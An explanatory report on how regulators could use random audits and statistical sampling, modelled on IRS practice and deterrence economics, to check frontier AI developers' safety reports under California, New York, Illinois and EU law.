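# Random audits and statistical sampling as checks on AI developers' safety reports

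## What do frontier AI developers report about safety, and how can a regulator check it?

In a random audit, an inspector picks by chance what to examine. Tax authorities use random audits to check the returns people file on their own income, and financial auditors sample invoices and payments to check the accounts companies prepare about themselves. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, because the companies that build the most capable AI models run most of the tests on those models, keep the records, and write the documents that tell governments and the public how dangerous the models may be. New laws in the United States and the European Union require these companies to report on safety, but contain much less on how to detect a false report.

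### Who must report, and what

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025). The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same two thresholds.

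None of the three statutes gives the number of companies it covers. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that the Illinois law covers. Google, Meta and xAI are likely to be covered too, and a fair guess is that each state's law covers five to ten companies. New York and Illinois must both publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed with them, which should provide better figures.

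California requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what they do when a model crosses one, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must comply with their own frameworks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, unless they set a different schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only a basic transparency report, with details such as the model's release date and intended uses, but all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents.

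"Catastrophic risk" here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, and is caused by one of the following: a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

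New York's and Illinois's laws follow California's almost clause by clause but set shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, and the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit and framework requirements start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

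The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it sets no minimum revenue. This probably covers one or two dozen companies. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains in more detail how companies can meet these duties. A company that signs the safety chapter gives the AI Office a safety framework, and a report on each model before it goes on the market.

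| Law | In effect from | Who receives the reports | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |
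| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |

At the end of 2026, only the Californian and European duties were in operation. On November 18, California published recommendations for further legislation, including ongoing oversight requirements for developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

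### Four kinds of claim

From here on, a "safety report" means any statement a developer gives a regulator or the public about a model's risks, test results, safeguards or incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts such information by subject: how the developer built and deployed the model, what risks and harms it found, and what it did about them. Someone checking a report needs to sort its claims slightly differently, by the records that could prove them wrong. The examples below are invented, but each matches something the laws require.

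A developer might report a test result, for example that its model correctly answered 12 of 200 questions about making a virus more transmissible, well under the company's danger threshold of 40. An examiner can reread the model's answers and the grades, which are on file, or run the test again. The score doesn't show how hard the testers tried to get good answers out of the model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of an evaluation.

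Claims about safeguards in use cover a period of time. For example, the claim that a filter screens every request for help with chemical weapons covers millions of requests over months, during which engineers keep changing the system. An inspection on one afternoon establishes little about the other days. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The relevant evidence is in a very large number of logs and configuration records.

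Developers also make claims about the procedures they followed. A developer might state that a safety committee reviewed the risk assessment before the company released a model on March 3. To check this, an examiner would look for minutes, signatures and time stamps, and would interview the people who attended. These claims matter legally in all three states, because a large frontier developer must carry out any review step it writes into its framework.

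Incident claims are hard to check because the most important one is usually negative, such as "no critical safety incident occurred this quarter." A regulator cannot pull a file on an event that nobody recorded. The statutory definition also leaves out a good deal. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a stolen-weights incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could steal a company's best model, and if nobody was hurt, the company could truthfully report no incident of that type. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers also report near misses, meaning harms that could have happened but did not.

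### Lies, omissions and mistakes

Developers have a reason to slant their safety reports because the results can hurt their business. A test score above the threshold can oblige a company, under its own framework, to add safeguards or hold back a release while competitors go ahead. A disclosed failure can put off customers and investors. The laws add another motive. In New York, a large frontier developer breaks the law if it departs from its framework, and breaks it again if it makes a materially false statement about having complied. The maximum fine is the same for each violation. A company that has skipped a required step therefore admits a violation if it reports truthfully, whereas a false report exposes it to a second fine only if somebody checks.

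This explains why Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries. It does not show that any particular company misreports. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use their confidential information. Brundage and colleagues raise the possibility that negative findings are softened or withheld before the public sees them.

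A safety report can mislead readers through a lie, an omission, or an honest error. Suppose a developer runs a dangerous-capability test 20 times and the model crosses the threshold in three of the runs. The company lies if it writes that no run crossed the threshold. It misleads by omission if it describes only the other 17 runs, though every sentence may be accurate. It makes an honest error if a faulty script dropped the three runs before anyone saw them.

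All three American statutes prohibit a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, which covers lies and probably omissions too, since a selective account can mislead. They exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless mistake is not exempt. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years.

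An examiner looks for a discrepancy before asking what caused it, which is the reverse of the legal order. Comparing the report with the test records reveals the same discrepancy of three runs whether it came from deceit or from a bad script. The cause is often much harder to prove than the discrepancy.

### What an audit is, in one example

In an audit, a person checks someone else's claims against the evidence behind them. A developer's safety report might contain 40 separate claims, while the regulator has enough staff to examine only ten.

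In a targeted audit, the regulator chooses the ten claims because something looks wrong. For example, a former employee may have called, or a test score may have dropped suspiciously since the last model. In a random audit, the regulator numbers the claims from 1 to 40 and has a computer draw ten at random, so every claim has a known probability of selection. The sampling unit is the thing drawn, in this case a single claim. The audit probability is the chance that a given unit gets examined, here 10 in 40, or 25 percent.

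Suppose the developer claims that its chemical-weapons filter ran on all 31 days of March, when it was off on four of them. Even if the draw selects this claim, the examiner may not notice that it is false. If the logs are genuine and she has time to check ten days, also picked at random, there is about a 19 percent chance that the filter was working on all ten and an 81 percent chance that she hits at least one bad day. That 81 percent is the detection probability, the chance that an examination finds a falsehood when there is one. The chance that the claim is both selected and found to be false is 0.25 × 0.81, or roughly 20 percent.

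The example uses two sampling units, first claims and then days. A regulator could also sample companies, test runs or single log entries, and the choice of unit changes the arithmetic a great deal. If the regulator draws one of five companies at random each year, each company has a 20 percent chance of being audited, and four go unexamined that year.

There is as much reason to doubt the detection probability as any other number in the calculation. It was high because the logs were accurate, but a company willing to lie in a report may also be willing to alter the records behind it. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice on the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge that the top two levels are not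 yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### Measuring misreporting and discouraging it

Random audits serve two purposes, and a programme that does well at one can fail at the other.

One purpose of random sampling is to estimate how many of a report's claims are false. Suppose the regulator checks ten of the 40 claims and finds that two are false. Because the ten were chosen at random, it can estimate that about eight of the 40 are false. The estimate is rough because, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence and assuming the examiners missed nothing, the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 20. If the regulator had instead chosen ten claims that looked suspicious, it would probably have found more false ones but learned almost nothing about the other 30.

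A regulator can sample some claims at higher rates than others, as long as every claim has a known, nonzero chance of selection. For example, it might examine a random half of the claims about biological weapons and one in twenty of the claims about supported languages, then weight the results to account for the different rates.

The other purpose of random audits is to deter developers from making false statements in the first place. A company that knows what triggers a targeted audit can limit its false statements to claims that won't trigger one. When claims are selected at random, it can't predict which will be checked, so it has to weigh the gain from each false statement against a 20 percent chance of exposure and the penalty that would follow.

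Audits can deter misreporting only if the developer knows about them in advance and expects to suffer some consequence if caught. A regulator could sample claims to learn how common misreporting is without announcing the programme or fining anyone, but this would not discourage misreporting. Penalties can also interfere with measurement, since staff who fear a fine have a reason to keep thinner records. A well-publicised threat might improve reports across the industry even if the regulator examines too few claims to detect the improvement.

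### Do AI regulators choose at random?

The laws described above do not provide for random audits. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers submit, and may review those from the public. The New York State Senate's (2026) bill amending the RAISE Act gives an office in that state the same task. Neither office is required to check a sample of the reports against the company's own records. Neither California's reporting provisions nor the New York Act lets the receiving office enter a company and obtain files on its own authority, although an attorney general who sues can demand documents through the courts.

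The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closer to routine checking. The engrossed version, printed before final passage, requires every large frontier developer to be audited every year, so none are selected at random. Auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", which allows them to sample test runs or log entries but does not require it. A small provision would help anyone who does sample by requiring developers to supply the summaries of their risk assessments in machine-readable form, expressly to make model claims easier to verify.

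Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. These audits are targeted, since missing information or a suspected risk prompts them.

Agencies sometimes select cases at random as an internal practice without a statute requiring it, so the text of these laws cannot show whether an AI regulator has done so. New York's office has the clearest opportunity to introduce random selection, because it may write rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. However, a rule letting it select a developer's test logs at random would probably face a legal challenge over whether it exceeded that authority.

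## How do tax authorities use random audits?

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax authority, began random audits in 1964 and uses them mainly to measure misreporting. It now plans to select about 4,000 individual returns a year. The IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at more than 165 million, so the chance of selection is about one in 40,000, too low to deter misreporting. The IRS relies on a much larger programme of targeted audits to catch and deter cheats, and uses the results of the random audits to decide where to target them.

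### From 1964 to the National Research Program

The first programme, the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, intensively audited about 50,000 individual returns roughly every three years (Erard 2002, *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*). Erard, an economist who has built statistical models for the IRS, adds that most tax agencies avoided measuring misreporting and relied on substitutes, such as the share of revenue that arrives without any enforcement. An agency could raise that share to 100 percent by giving up enforcement, but taxpayers would then presumably cheat more. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it judged the honesty of safety reports by how few false ones it had come across.

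The last round covered tax year 1988, and the next random sample of individual returns covered tax year 2001. For more than a decade, the IRS therefore had to use ageing data to help choose whom to audit.

The National Research Program ended the gap in random audits and is still the IRS's source of them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed the first round closely. According to its *Tax Administration* (2003), the IRS planned to review about 47,000 returns. To reduce the burden on taxpayers, staff first gathered what the IRS and third parties already knew about each return, and closed some cases without contacting the taxpayer.

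The final sample included about 45,000 returns. Starting with tax year 2006, the IRS took smaller annual samples and pooled them over three years. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) describes later changes, which the IRS attributes to declining resources.

| Tax year | Returns sampled | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First round of the programme |
| 2006–2014 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year | Annual samples, pooled over three years |
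| 2015 | 14,200 | Last sample on this scale |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Only people who claimed certain tax credits |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | New, smaller design |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half by the traditional method, half with machine learning |
| 2020 | 1,500 | Machine learning only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | Machine learning only |

Cutting a sample to a quarter of its size generally doubles the margin of error. Small samples are most limiting when analysts study a particular group, such as farmers or landlords, because only a few dozen of the returns may come from that group.

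### One cycle, step by step

The cycle starts with the sampling frame, the list from which the IRS draws its sample. The list contains only filed individual income tax returns, so the IRS has to estimate the tax lost to non-filers by other means.

Statisticians then use stratified sampling, which means sorting the returns into groups, or strata, by features such as reported income, self-employment and claims for certain tax credits, and drawing at random within each group. They draw a larger share of some groups so that the sample contains enough returns of the rarer kinds.

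The IRS describes how it handles selected returns in *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (Risler, Fieman and colleagues, 2022). A specialist called a classifier compares each return with the forms that employers, banks and others have sent in, and marks the items that an examiner must check. These include anything large or odd, and most items that no outside form can confirm. If a simple return matches the forms and nothing seems to be missing, the IRS accepts it and the taxpayer never hears about the audit. If a return raises only a few simple questions, an examiner settles them by letter and telephone. For more complicated returns, an examiner meets the taxpayer, sometimes at the taxpayer's place of business.

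Random audits usually cover more items than targeted ones because the IRS is trying to determine the correct tax for the whole return, not just resolve one suspicion. Examiners may also widen an audit if they find something unexpected.

The tax authority then weights the audit results to estimate the total for the whole population. Suppose there are a million small traders and 20,000 people with very high incomes, and the IRS audits 500 of the traders and 200 of the rich. Each audited trader represents 2,000 traders, and each audited rich person represents 100 rich people. If the audited traders understated their tax by an average of $1,500 and the audited rich by $10,000, the estimated total is $1.5 billion plus $0.2 billion, or $1.7 billion. An analyst who applied the unweighted average of the 700 audits to the whole population would get about $4 billion, because rich people make up 2 percent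 of the population but nearly 30 percent of the sample.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) weighted the results of random audits for tax years 2014 and 2015 to represent all sole proprietors, people who run an unincorporated business alone. It estimated that 28 percent of the roughly 21.5 million sole proprietors reported their business income correctly. About 65 percent reported too little, by $13,500 on average, and 7.5 percent reported too much.

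### The tax gap and the scoring of returns

The best-known product of the random audits is the IRS's estimate of the tax gap, the difference between the tax that people and businesses owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. For tax years 2014 to 2016, the estimate was $496 billion a year, or 15 percent of the tax due. The IRS expected to collect $68 billion of this eventually, leaving a net gap of $428 billion.

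The IRS uses the random audits of individual returns to produce its estimates for individual income tax ($278 billion) and self-employment tax ($53 billion), which together make up about two thirds of the total. It estimates the rest by other methods. For the largest corporations, it has no random sample and extrapolates from targeted audits. It publishes no margin of error for the total because it has found no good way to combine the errors of so many methods.

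The IRS also cannot say how much of the tax gap comes from cheating, because it lacks the data to separate lies from honest mistakes. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimated the fraudulent part at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, partly by simulating fraud within the gap. Reilly reports in *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds* that Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, objected that GAO had defined fraud too broadly and had included what ordinary noncompliance could explain. An AI regulator that sampled safety reports could expect a similar dispute over how many of the false claims were lies.

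The IRS also uses the results to decide whom to audit in future. Because the random sample contains honest and dishonest returns of every type, analysts can work out which features go with understated tax. They use these features to build a formula that scores each new return. For many years this score was called the Discriminant Function, or DIF, score. If the audits showed that traders with high car expenses and low sales usually owed more than they had reported, new returns with that pattern would score higher. IRS staff then review the high-scoring returns and decide which to audit.

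However, the IRS does not always act on what it measures. In 2024, GAO found that the agency's plan for spending tens of billions of dollars in new funding included no initiative on sole proprietors, though they had consistently been the largest contributor to the tax gap.

### Why targeted audits cannot measure misreporting

Targeted audits are far more common than random ones. When Erard wrote, the IRS carried out over 700,000 targeted audits of individual returns a year. The IRS chooses these returns because they look suspicious, so the audits don't provide an inexpensive measure of misreporting across all returns.

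An analyst can correct for some of this. If the IRS audits landlords more often than other people, for example, the analyst can compare audited landlords with unaudited ones. It is harder to correct for information that the classifier saw but the database doesn't contain. Erard gives an invented example in which the IRS flags every return with more than $1,000 of charitable donations. Half of these returns have genuine receipts attached, so the classifier sends only the other half for audit, and the examiners find that those taxpayers overstated their donations by 25 percent on average. An analyst who doesn't know about the receipts concludes that all the flagged taxpayers overstated their donations by 25 percent on average. If both halves claimed similar amounts, the correct figure is about half that. Statisticians call this selection bias.

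Erard and Jonathan Feinstein, an economist at Yale, developed a partial remedy. Their model jointly estimates how likely the IRS is to audit a return and how much tax the return understates. If returns that were more likely to be audited than their recorded features predict also understate more tax than those features predict, the classifiers probably saw something that the database doesn't show. The model then lowers its predictions for the unaudited returns. Erard applied the method to estate tax returns filed in 1992. The audited returns made up about 17 percent of the total and accounted for 34 percent of the estimated gap, so the average audited estate owed about two and a half times as much undeclared tax as the average unaudited one.

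This correction depends on assumptions about how the errors are distributed, and only a random sample can show whether they hold. The scoring of returns has the same weakness, because a formula built only from targeted audits reflects the hunches of the classifiers who chose those returns and does little to detect kinds of cheating they never thought to look for.

### Estimating what the examiners missed

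Random selection removes selection bias, but examiners can still miss unreported income. The IRS measured how much they missed in a study from 1976, in which examiners carried out random audits without the forms that employers, banks and other payers file. The agency later compared the results with those forms. Of the unreported income shown on the forms, examiners had missed $2.28 for every dollar they found, so they caught about 30 percent. To account for such misses, the IRS began to multiply the unreported income that examiners found without the forms, typically by 3.28.

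In the late 1980s Feinstein proposed detection controlled estimation, which uses audit results to estimate the income that examiners miss. It relies on some examiners finding more than others. Suppose two examiners each audit 20 similar plumbers. One finds an average of $9,000 in unreported income and the other finds $6,000. If the plumbers are alike, the second examiner has probably missed at least a third of what was there. The method therefore raises the second examiner's results towards those of the first.

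The IRS has to separate differences between examiners from differences between taxpayers in its audit data. Its statisticians use two equations to predict whether a return understates a given kind of income, and by how much. They use a third to estimate what fraction of the understatement a particular examiner would find, given the examiner's type, experience and identity. They can usually judge an individual examiner only if he or she has audited at least 15 returns with that kind of income.

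The equations give nearly every return some small chance of hidden income. For each return, a computer draws a random number to determine whether to add the full predicted amount or nothing, because adding a little to every return would be unrealistic. A return with a 30 percent chance of hidden income gets the full amount in about three draws out of ten. The computer repeats this ten times for the whole sample, calculates the tax each time, and averages the results.

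The adjustment nearly doubles the estimate of underreported individual income tax for 2014 to 2016, from the $145 billion a year implied by the examiners' own findings to $278 billion. The estimate rises from $34 billion to $80 billion for sole proprietors, and from $4 billion to $18 billion for capital gains. For tax credits it rises only from $38 billion to $42 billion, because the method adjusts for missed income and affects credits only indirectly.

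GAO found that outside users of the tax gap figures doubt the adjustment, and IRS research officials told GAO that they do not know whether the result is too high or too low. It could be too low because the method compares examiners with a hypothetical best examiner, so it adds nothing for what even the best examiners miss, such as a well-hidden offshore account. A pilot with returns showing more than $30 million of income provides some evidence of this. Specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed the same returns as the examiners who normally do the random audits, and generally identified different problems.

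The estimate could also be too high. An examiner who wrongly disallows legitimate expenses will look skilled, and the method will then raise everyone else's results to match. The same could happen if managers give the worst cases to their best examiners in ways that the statistical controls don't capture.

Even the unadjusted figure includes some guesses. Examiners typically disallow the whole Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for lower-paid workers, when a claimant doesn't answer the audit letters. The tax gap estimate counts the disallowed credit as misreporting, although some of these claimants were probably entitled to the money.

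The IRS cannot settle the matter with a second audit, because it cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. Feinstein's early results were close to the estimates based on the 1976 study. This is only partly reassuring, because the study measured only missed income that appeared on somebody's form, and the largest adjustments today are for income that mostly appears on no form. The $145 billion figure is better supported than the $278 billion figure, though it is very likely too low.

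A regulator of AI developers would also need to correct for false claims that examiners miss. If they miss half of the false claims in a random sample, safety reports will look more truthful than they are. The regulator would find it hard to use detection controlled estimation, which needs many examiners who have each worked on many similar cases. A regulator overseeing five to ten companies is unlikely to have them.

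### Income that somebody else reports

The random audits have also produced strong evidence that people misreport more when the IRS lacks third-party information, which is data about a taxpayer that comes from someone else. An American employer reports each worker's wages to the worker and to the IRS, and withholds tax from every pay cheque. If a worker declares less than the employer reported, the IRS's computers will probably detect the mismatch. When a customer pays a plumber in cash, the customer doesn't report the payment to the IRS, so there is no record to compare with the plumber's tax return.

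Risler and colleagues sort income by how much of it third parties report. The shares in the table are net of overreporting and include an estimate of the income that examiners missed.

| Third-party information | Examples | Share of income misreported | Tax gap, examiners' findings only | Tax gap, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with tax withheld | Wages | 1% | $3 billion | $7 billion |
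| Strong, no mandatory withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% | $7 billion | $15 billion |
| Some | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% | $10 billion | $43 billion |
| Little or none | Sole proprietors, farms, rents | 55% | $50 billion | $126 billion |

Much of the last row comes from the disputed adjustment. A rough calculation, which assumes that tax rises in proportion to income, suggests that the examiners' findings alone would give misreporting rates of under 1 percent, 3 percent, 4 percent and about a third. The large difference between wages and business income would therefore remain without the adjustment, although the exact figure of 55 percent depends heavily on the model.

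The comparison does not prove that the forms themselves make people report honestly. Sole proprietors have more complicated accounts than employees and more chances to make innocent mistakes, and they must set aside the money for their taxes themselves. Withholding probably explains part of the difference between wages and dividends. But taxpayers know which income the IRS can already see, and officials told GAO that this gives taxpayers a reason to report it correctly.

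The United States recently loosened this check for overtime pay. A law of July 2025 made part of that pay deductible and waived employers' duty to report the amounts for that year. Holtzblatt (2026), in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, told Congress that 25 million filers had claimed the deduction by mid-April. That is about 15 percent of the returns the IRS handles in a year, whereas the Tax Policy Center, the research group where she works, estimated that only 9 percent of households and other tax units would benefit. Holtzblatt says that differences in definition probably don't explain the gap. Many of the extra claims may be mistakes, because the rules are hard to follow and workers had to calculate the amounts themselves.

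A developer's safety report is more like a sole proprietor's tax return than an employee's. An examiner who sees only the developer's own records is in much the same position as the tax examiners of 1976. A cloud provider's record of how much computing power the developer used could serve the same purpose as an employer's form, at least for claims about training runs. It would not show whether a committee met or whether a filter was on.

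### The programme in 2026

The IRS now uses machine learning to choose its random sample. Staff first sort returns into the traditional broad groups, and a model then scores each return for its risk of misreporting and the amount of tax at stake. To choose the first 1,500 returns, the IRS forms subgroups based on how much auditing each return could help it learn about new or recently unseen kinds of misreporting, and draws at random from every subgroup. It then picks the second part of the sample, usually 2,500 returns, from those likely to lead to a large change in tax.

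Only the first part works like a traditional random sample, in which every return has a chance of selection. Other things being equal, a sample of 1,500 returns gives a margin of error about three times as wide as the 14,200 of 2015. Better grouping may recover some of the lost precision, and pooling several years of data also helps. But the new samples have included fewer than 500 returns a year with the Earned Income Tax Credit, compared with more than 2,500 in the old ones. The IRS hopes to fill such gaps with data from targeted audits, which reintroduces selection bias.

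GAO criticised how the IRS introduced the change. The IRS dropped the traditional method after tax year 2019, before it had evaluated the new one, and had set no targets for judging it. Its finished documentation lacked the detail another analyst would need to run the selection independently. The IRS agreed to fix these problems. An AI regulator would benefit from writing documentation detailed enough to reproduce the selection before it draws its first sample, since a selected company may demand proof that it was chosen at random.

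Staff losses have since become the larger worry. The IRS workforce fell by 27 percent in 2025, from about 102,000 employees to about 74,000. By January 2026 the agency had 17,517 people in auditing and collection, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. New audits of individual returns fell by 30 percent between fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*.

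The tax blog Taxgirl (2026), citing the same inspector general's findings, reports that the division whose examiners carry out the random audits started no new examinations from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September. If the pause also covered random audits, the next samples will be late or incomplete.

Bisignano denies that the cuts have done damage. He told senators in April 2026 that technology had made up for the lost staff and that enforcement revenue was up 12 percent. But data that Reuters obtained under the Freedom of Information Act showed a 5 percent decline, according to FedScoop's *IRS chief tells receptive Republicans, doubting Democrats* (2026). Neither figure measures how truthfully people report. Audit revenue can fall because there are fewer auditors or because taxpayers have become more honest, and only a measure like the tax gap can distinguish the two.

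The IRS last published an estimate of the tax gap in October 2024, when it projected a gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022 (IRS, 2024). The projection applies misreporting rates from the 2014–2016 audits to a later and larger economy, so it cannot show whether people have become more or less honest since. The IRS had scheduled an update for the fall of 2025, but it had still not appeared on November 17, 2026, when EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) gave the old net figure as the most recent.

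Bisignano has questioned how useful the estimates are and says he is reviewing the data and methods to see how much of the gap the agency could realistically address. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, accepts that a review may be justified but argues that it should not delay publication. Johnson set up the current research programme at the IRS, so he has a stake in its reputation. His argument about timing is still good, because without an estimate from before the cuts, later estimates will be of little use for measuring the cuts' effect.

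A shortage of experts may be adding to the delay. In 2024, fewer than ten people produced the estimates, alongside other work. A year earlier, the Treasury's inspector general had warned that the estimates depended on the experience of the staff and could suffer if specialists left unexpectedly, in a report quoted by the blog Don't Mess With Taxes. At a Brookings (2026) event in March, a former IRS official said the agency had lost deep expertise in areas including research.

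Even in better years, data from random audits generally became available about three years after people filed their returns, and the estimates for 2014 to 2016 came out in October 2022. Holtzblatt expects Congress to have no reliable figures on compliance with the new overtime deduction before the deduction expires at the end of 2028. Frontier AI developers replace their models within months, so a regulator that took as long would publish error rates for safety reports on models that few people still used.

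## In theory, how do audit probability and penalty size affect truthful reporting?

Economists who study deterrence treat a false report as a gamble in which the filer gains if nobody notices and loses if somebody does. An authority can make the gamble less attractive by checking more often or raising the penalty. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) applied this reasoning to offences of every kind, including tax evasion. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money, so he needed no special theory of criminal character. In 1972, Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo took the same approach in a model of income tax evasion that became the starting point for most later work on the subject.

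### When hiding income pays

Suppose a taxpayer can hide income on which she owes $1,000 of tax. If she declares it, she pays $1,000. If she hides it, she pays nothing unless the tax authority audits her return. In that case, assuming the auditor finds the income, she pays the $1,000 plus a penalty. Let p be the audit probability and s the penalty as a share of the evaded tax. On average, hiding the income costs her p × (1 + s) × $1,000. A risk-neutral taxpayer, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome, will therefore hide the income whenever

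p(1 + s) < 1.

The standard American penalty for a substantial understatement of tax is 20 percent. With s at 0.2, the tax authority must audit more than 83 percent of returns to make honesty the cheaper choice, because 1 divided by 1.2 is 0.83. At the 75 percent penalty for civil fraud, it must audit more than 57 percent. An authority that could audit only one return in 100 would need a penalty of 99 times the unpaid tax.

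Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic*, a later review of the theory, gives the example of a taxpayer who must pay double the tax if caught. Evasion then saves money on average whenever the audit probability is below 50 percent. The same threshold applies to risk-averse taxpayers, who would accept a somewhat worse average outcome to avoid uncertainty. They hide less income than a risk-neutral taxpayer would, but they still hide some, because hiding a small enough amount carries very little risk.

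Since real audit rates are well below 10 percent, the model seems to imply that almost everyone cheats. Sandmo thinks this reading is too literal. Taxpayers act on the audit probability they perceive, which some data suggest is much higher than the true one. Employees whose employers report their wages are almost certain to be caught if they underreport them, whatever the audit rate. Many people also have scruples or fear disgrace, which Sandmo adds to the model as a further deterrent to cheating.

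Allingham and Sandmo made the penalty depend on the amount of income hidden, so a higher tax rate makes evasion more rewarding without making the penalty heavier. In 1974, the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out that many countries instead base the penalty on the amount of tax evaded, as the formula above does. A higher tax rate then raises the penalty in proportion to the reward, so the condition doesn't depend on the tax rate.

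The same distinction applies to fines on companies. A fine set as a multiple of what the company gained from a false report rises with that gain. A fine with a fixed maximum in dollars, like those in California's and New York's AI laws, deters less as the gain grows.

### The same calculation for a developer

A company deciding whether to file a false report must also consider that an examiner may miss the falsehood, and that the company may keep its gain even after the regulator exposes the falsehood. Let g be the gain from a false report, d the detection probability and F the fine.

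If the company keeps the gain, lying leaves it no better off only when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

pdF ≥ g.

If the company forfeits the gain, discovery costs it g + F, and the condition becomes pd(g + F) ≥ g, or

pd ≥ g / (g + F).

A hypothetical developer's model crosses a danger threshold in testing, but the developer reports that it stayed below. The false report lets the developer release the model three months earlier, which is worth $50 million. The fine is $100 million, and audits detect half of the false reports they examine. If the developer keeps the $50 million even if caught, the regulator must audit every report to make the expected fine equal the gain (1 × 0.5 × $100 million = $50 million). If the developer forfeits the $50 million if caught, the chance of being caught must be at least 50/150, or one third, so the regulator must audit 67 percent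 of reports.

With the same gain and detection probability, other fines give the following results.

| Fine | Audit probability needed if the company keeps the gain | Audit probability needed if it forfeits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Impossible | Impossible |
| $50 million | Impossible | 100% |
| $100 million | 100% | 67% |
| $200 million | 50% | 40% |
| $500 million | 20% | 18% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 9.5% |

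"Impossible" means that the developer would still profit from lying even if the regulator audited every report. Better audits can sometimes solve that problem, since examiners in this example miss half of the falsehoods, but even perfect audits would not let a $25 million fine deter a developer that keeps a $50 million gain. If examiners found 80 percent of falsehoods instead of 50 percent, a $100 million fine would require an audit probability of 63 percent to deter a developer that keeps the gain and 42 percent to deter one that forfeits it.

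Forfeiture matters most when fines are small compared with the gain, but it is hard to achieve in full. A regulator with the right powers might confiscate three months of revenue, yet the developer may keep the customers who signed up in those months and the investors whom the early release impressed. If the regulator could recover only half of the $50 million, it would have to audit 80 percent of reports.

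The required audit probability is lower if a falsehood might come to light without an audit. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an employee exposes it whether or not the regulator audits the report, with the same consequences as if an audit had found it. The required audit probability then falls from 100 to 75 percent if the company keeps the gain, and from 67 to 33 percent if it forfeits it. Uncertainty in the courts raises the required probability. Sandmo notes that the basic tax model treats discovery as equivalent to conviction, although a court may not uphold what the auditor found. If courts upheld four findings in five, the 67 percent would rise to 83 percent.

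No regulator would know these figures so precisely. The regulator cannot observe g, and the company may have only a rough idea of what an early release is worth. A cautious regulator would base the audit probability on the largest gain it considers plausible, so it would usually audit more than it needs to.

### Rare audits and very large fines

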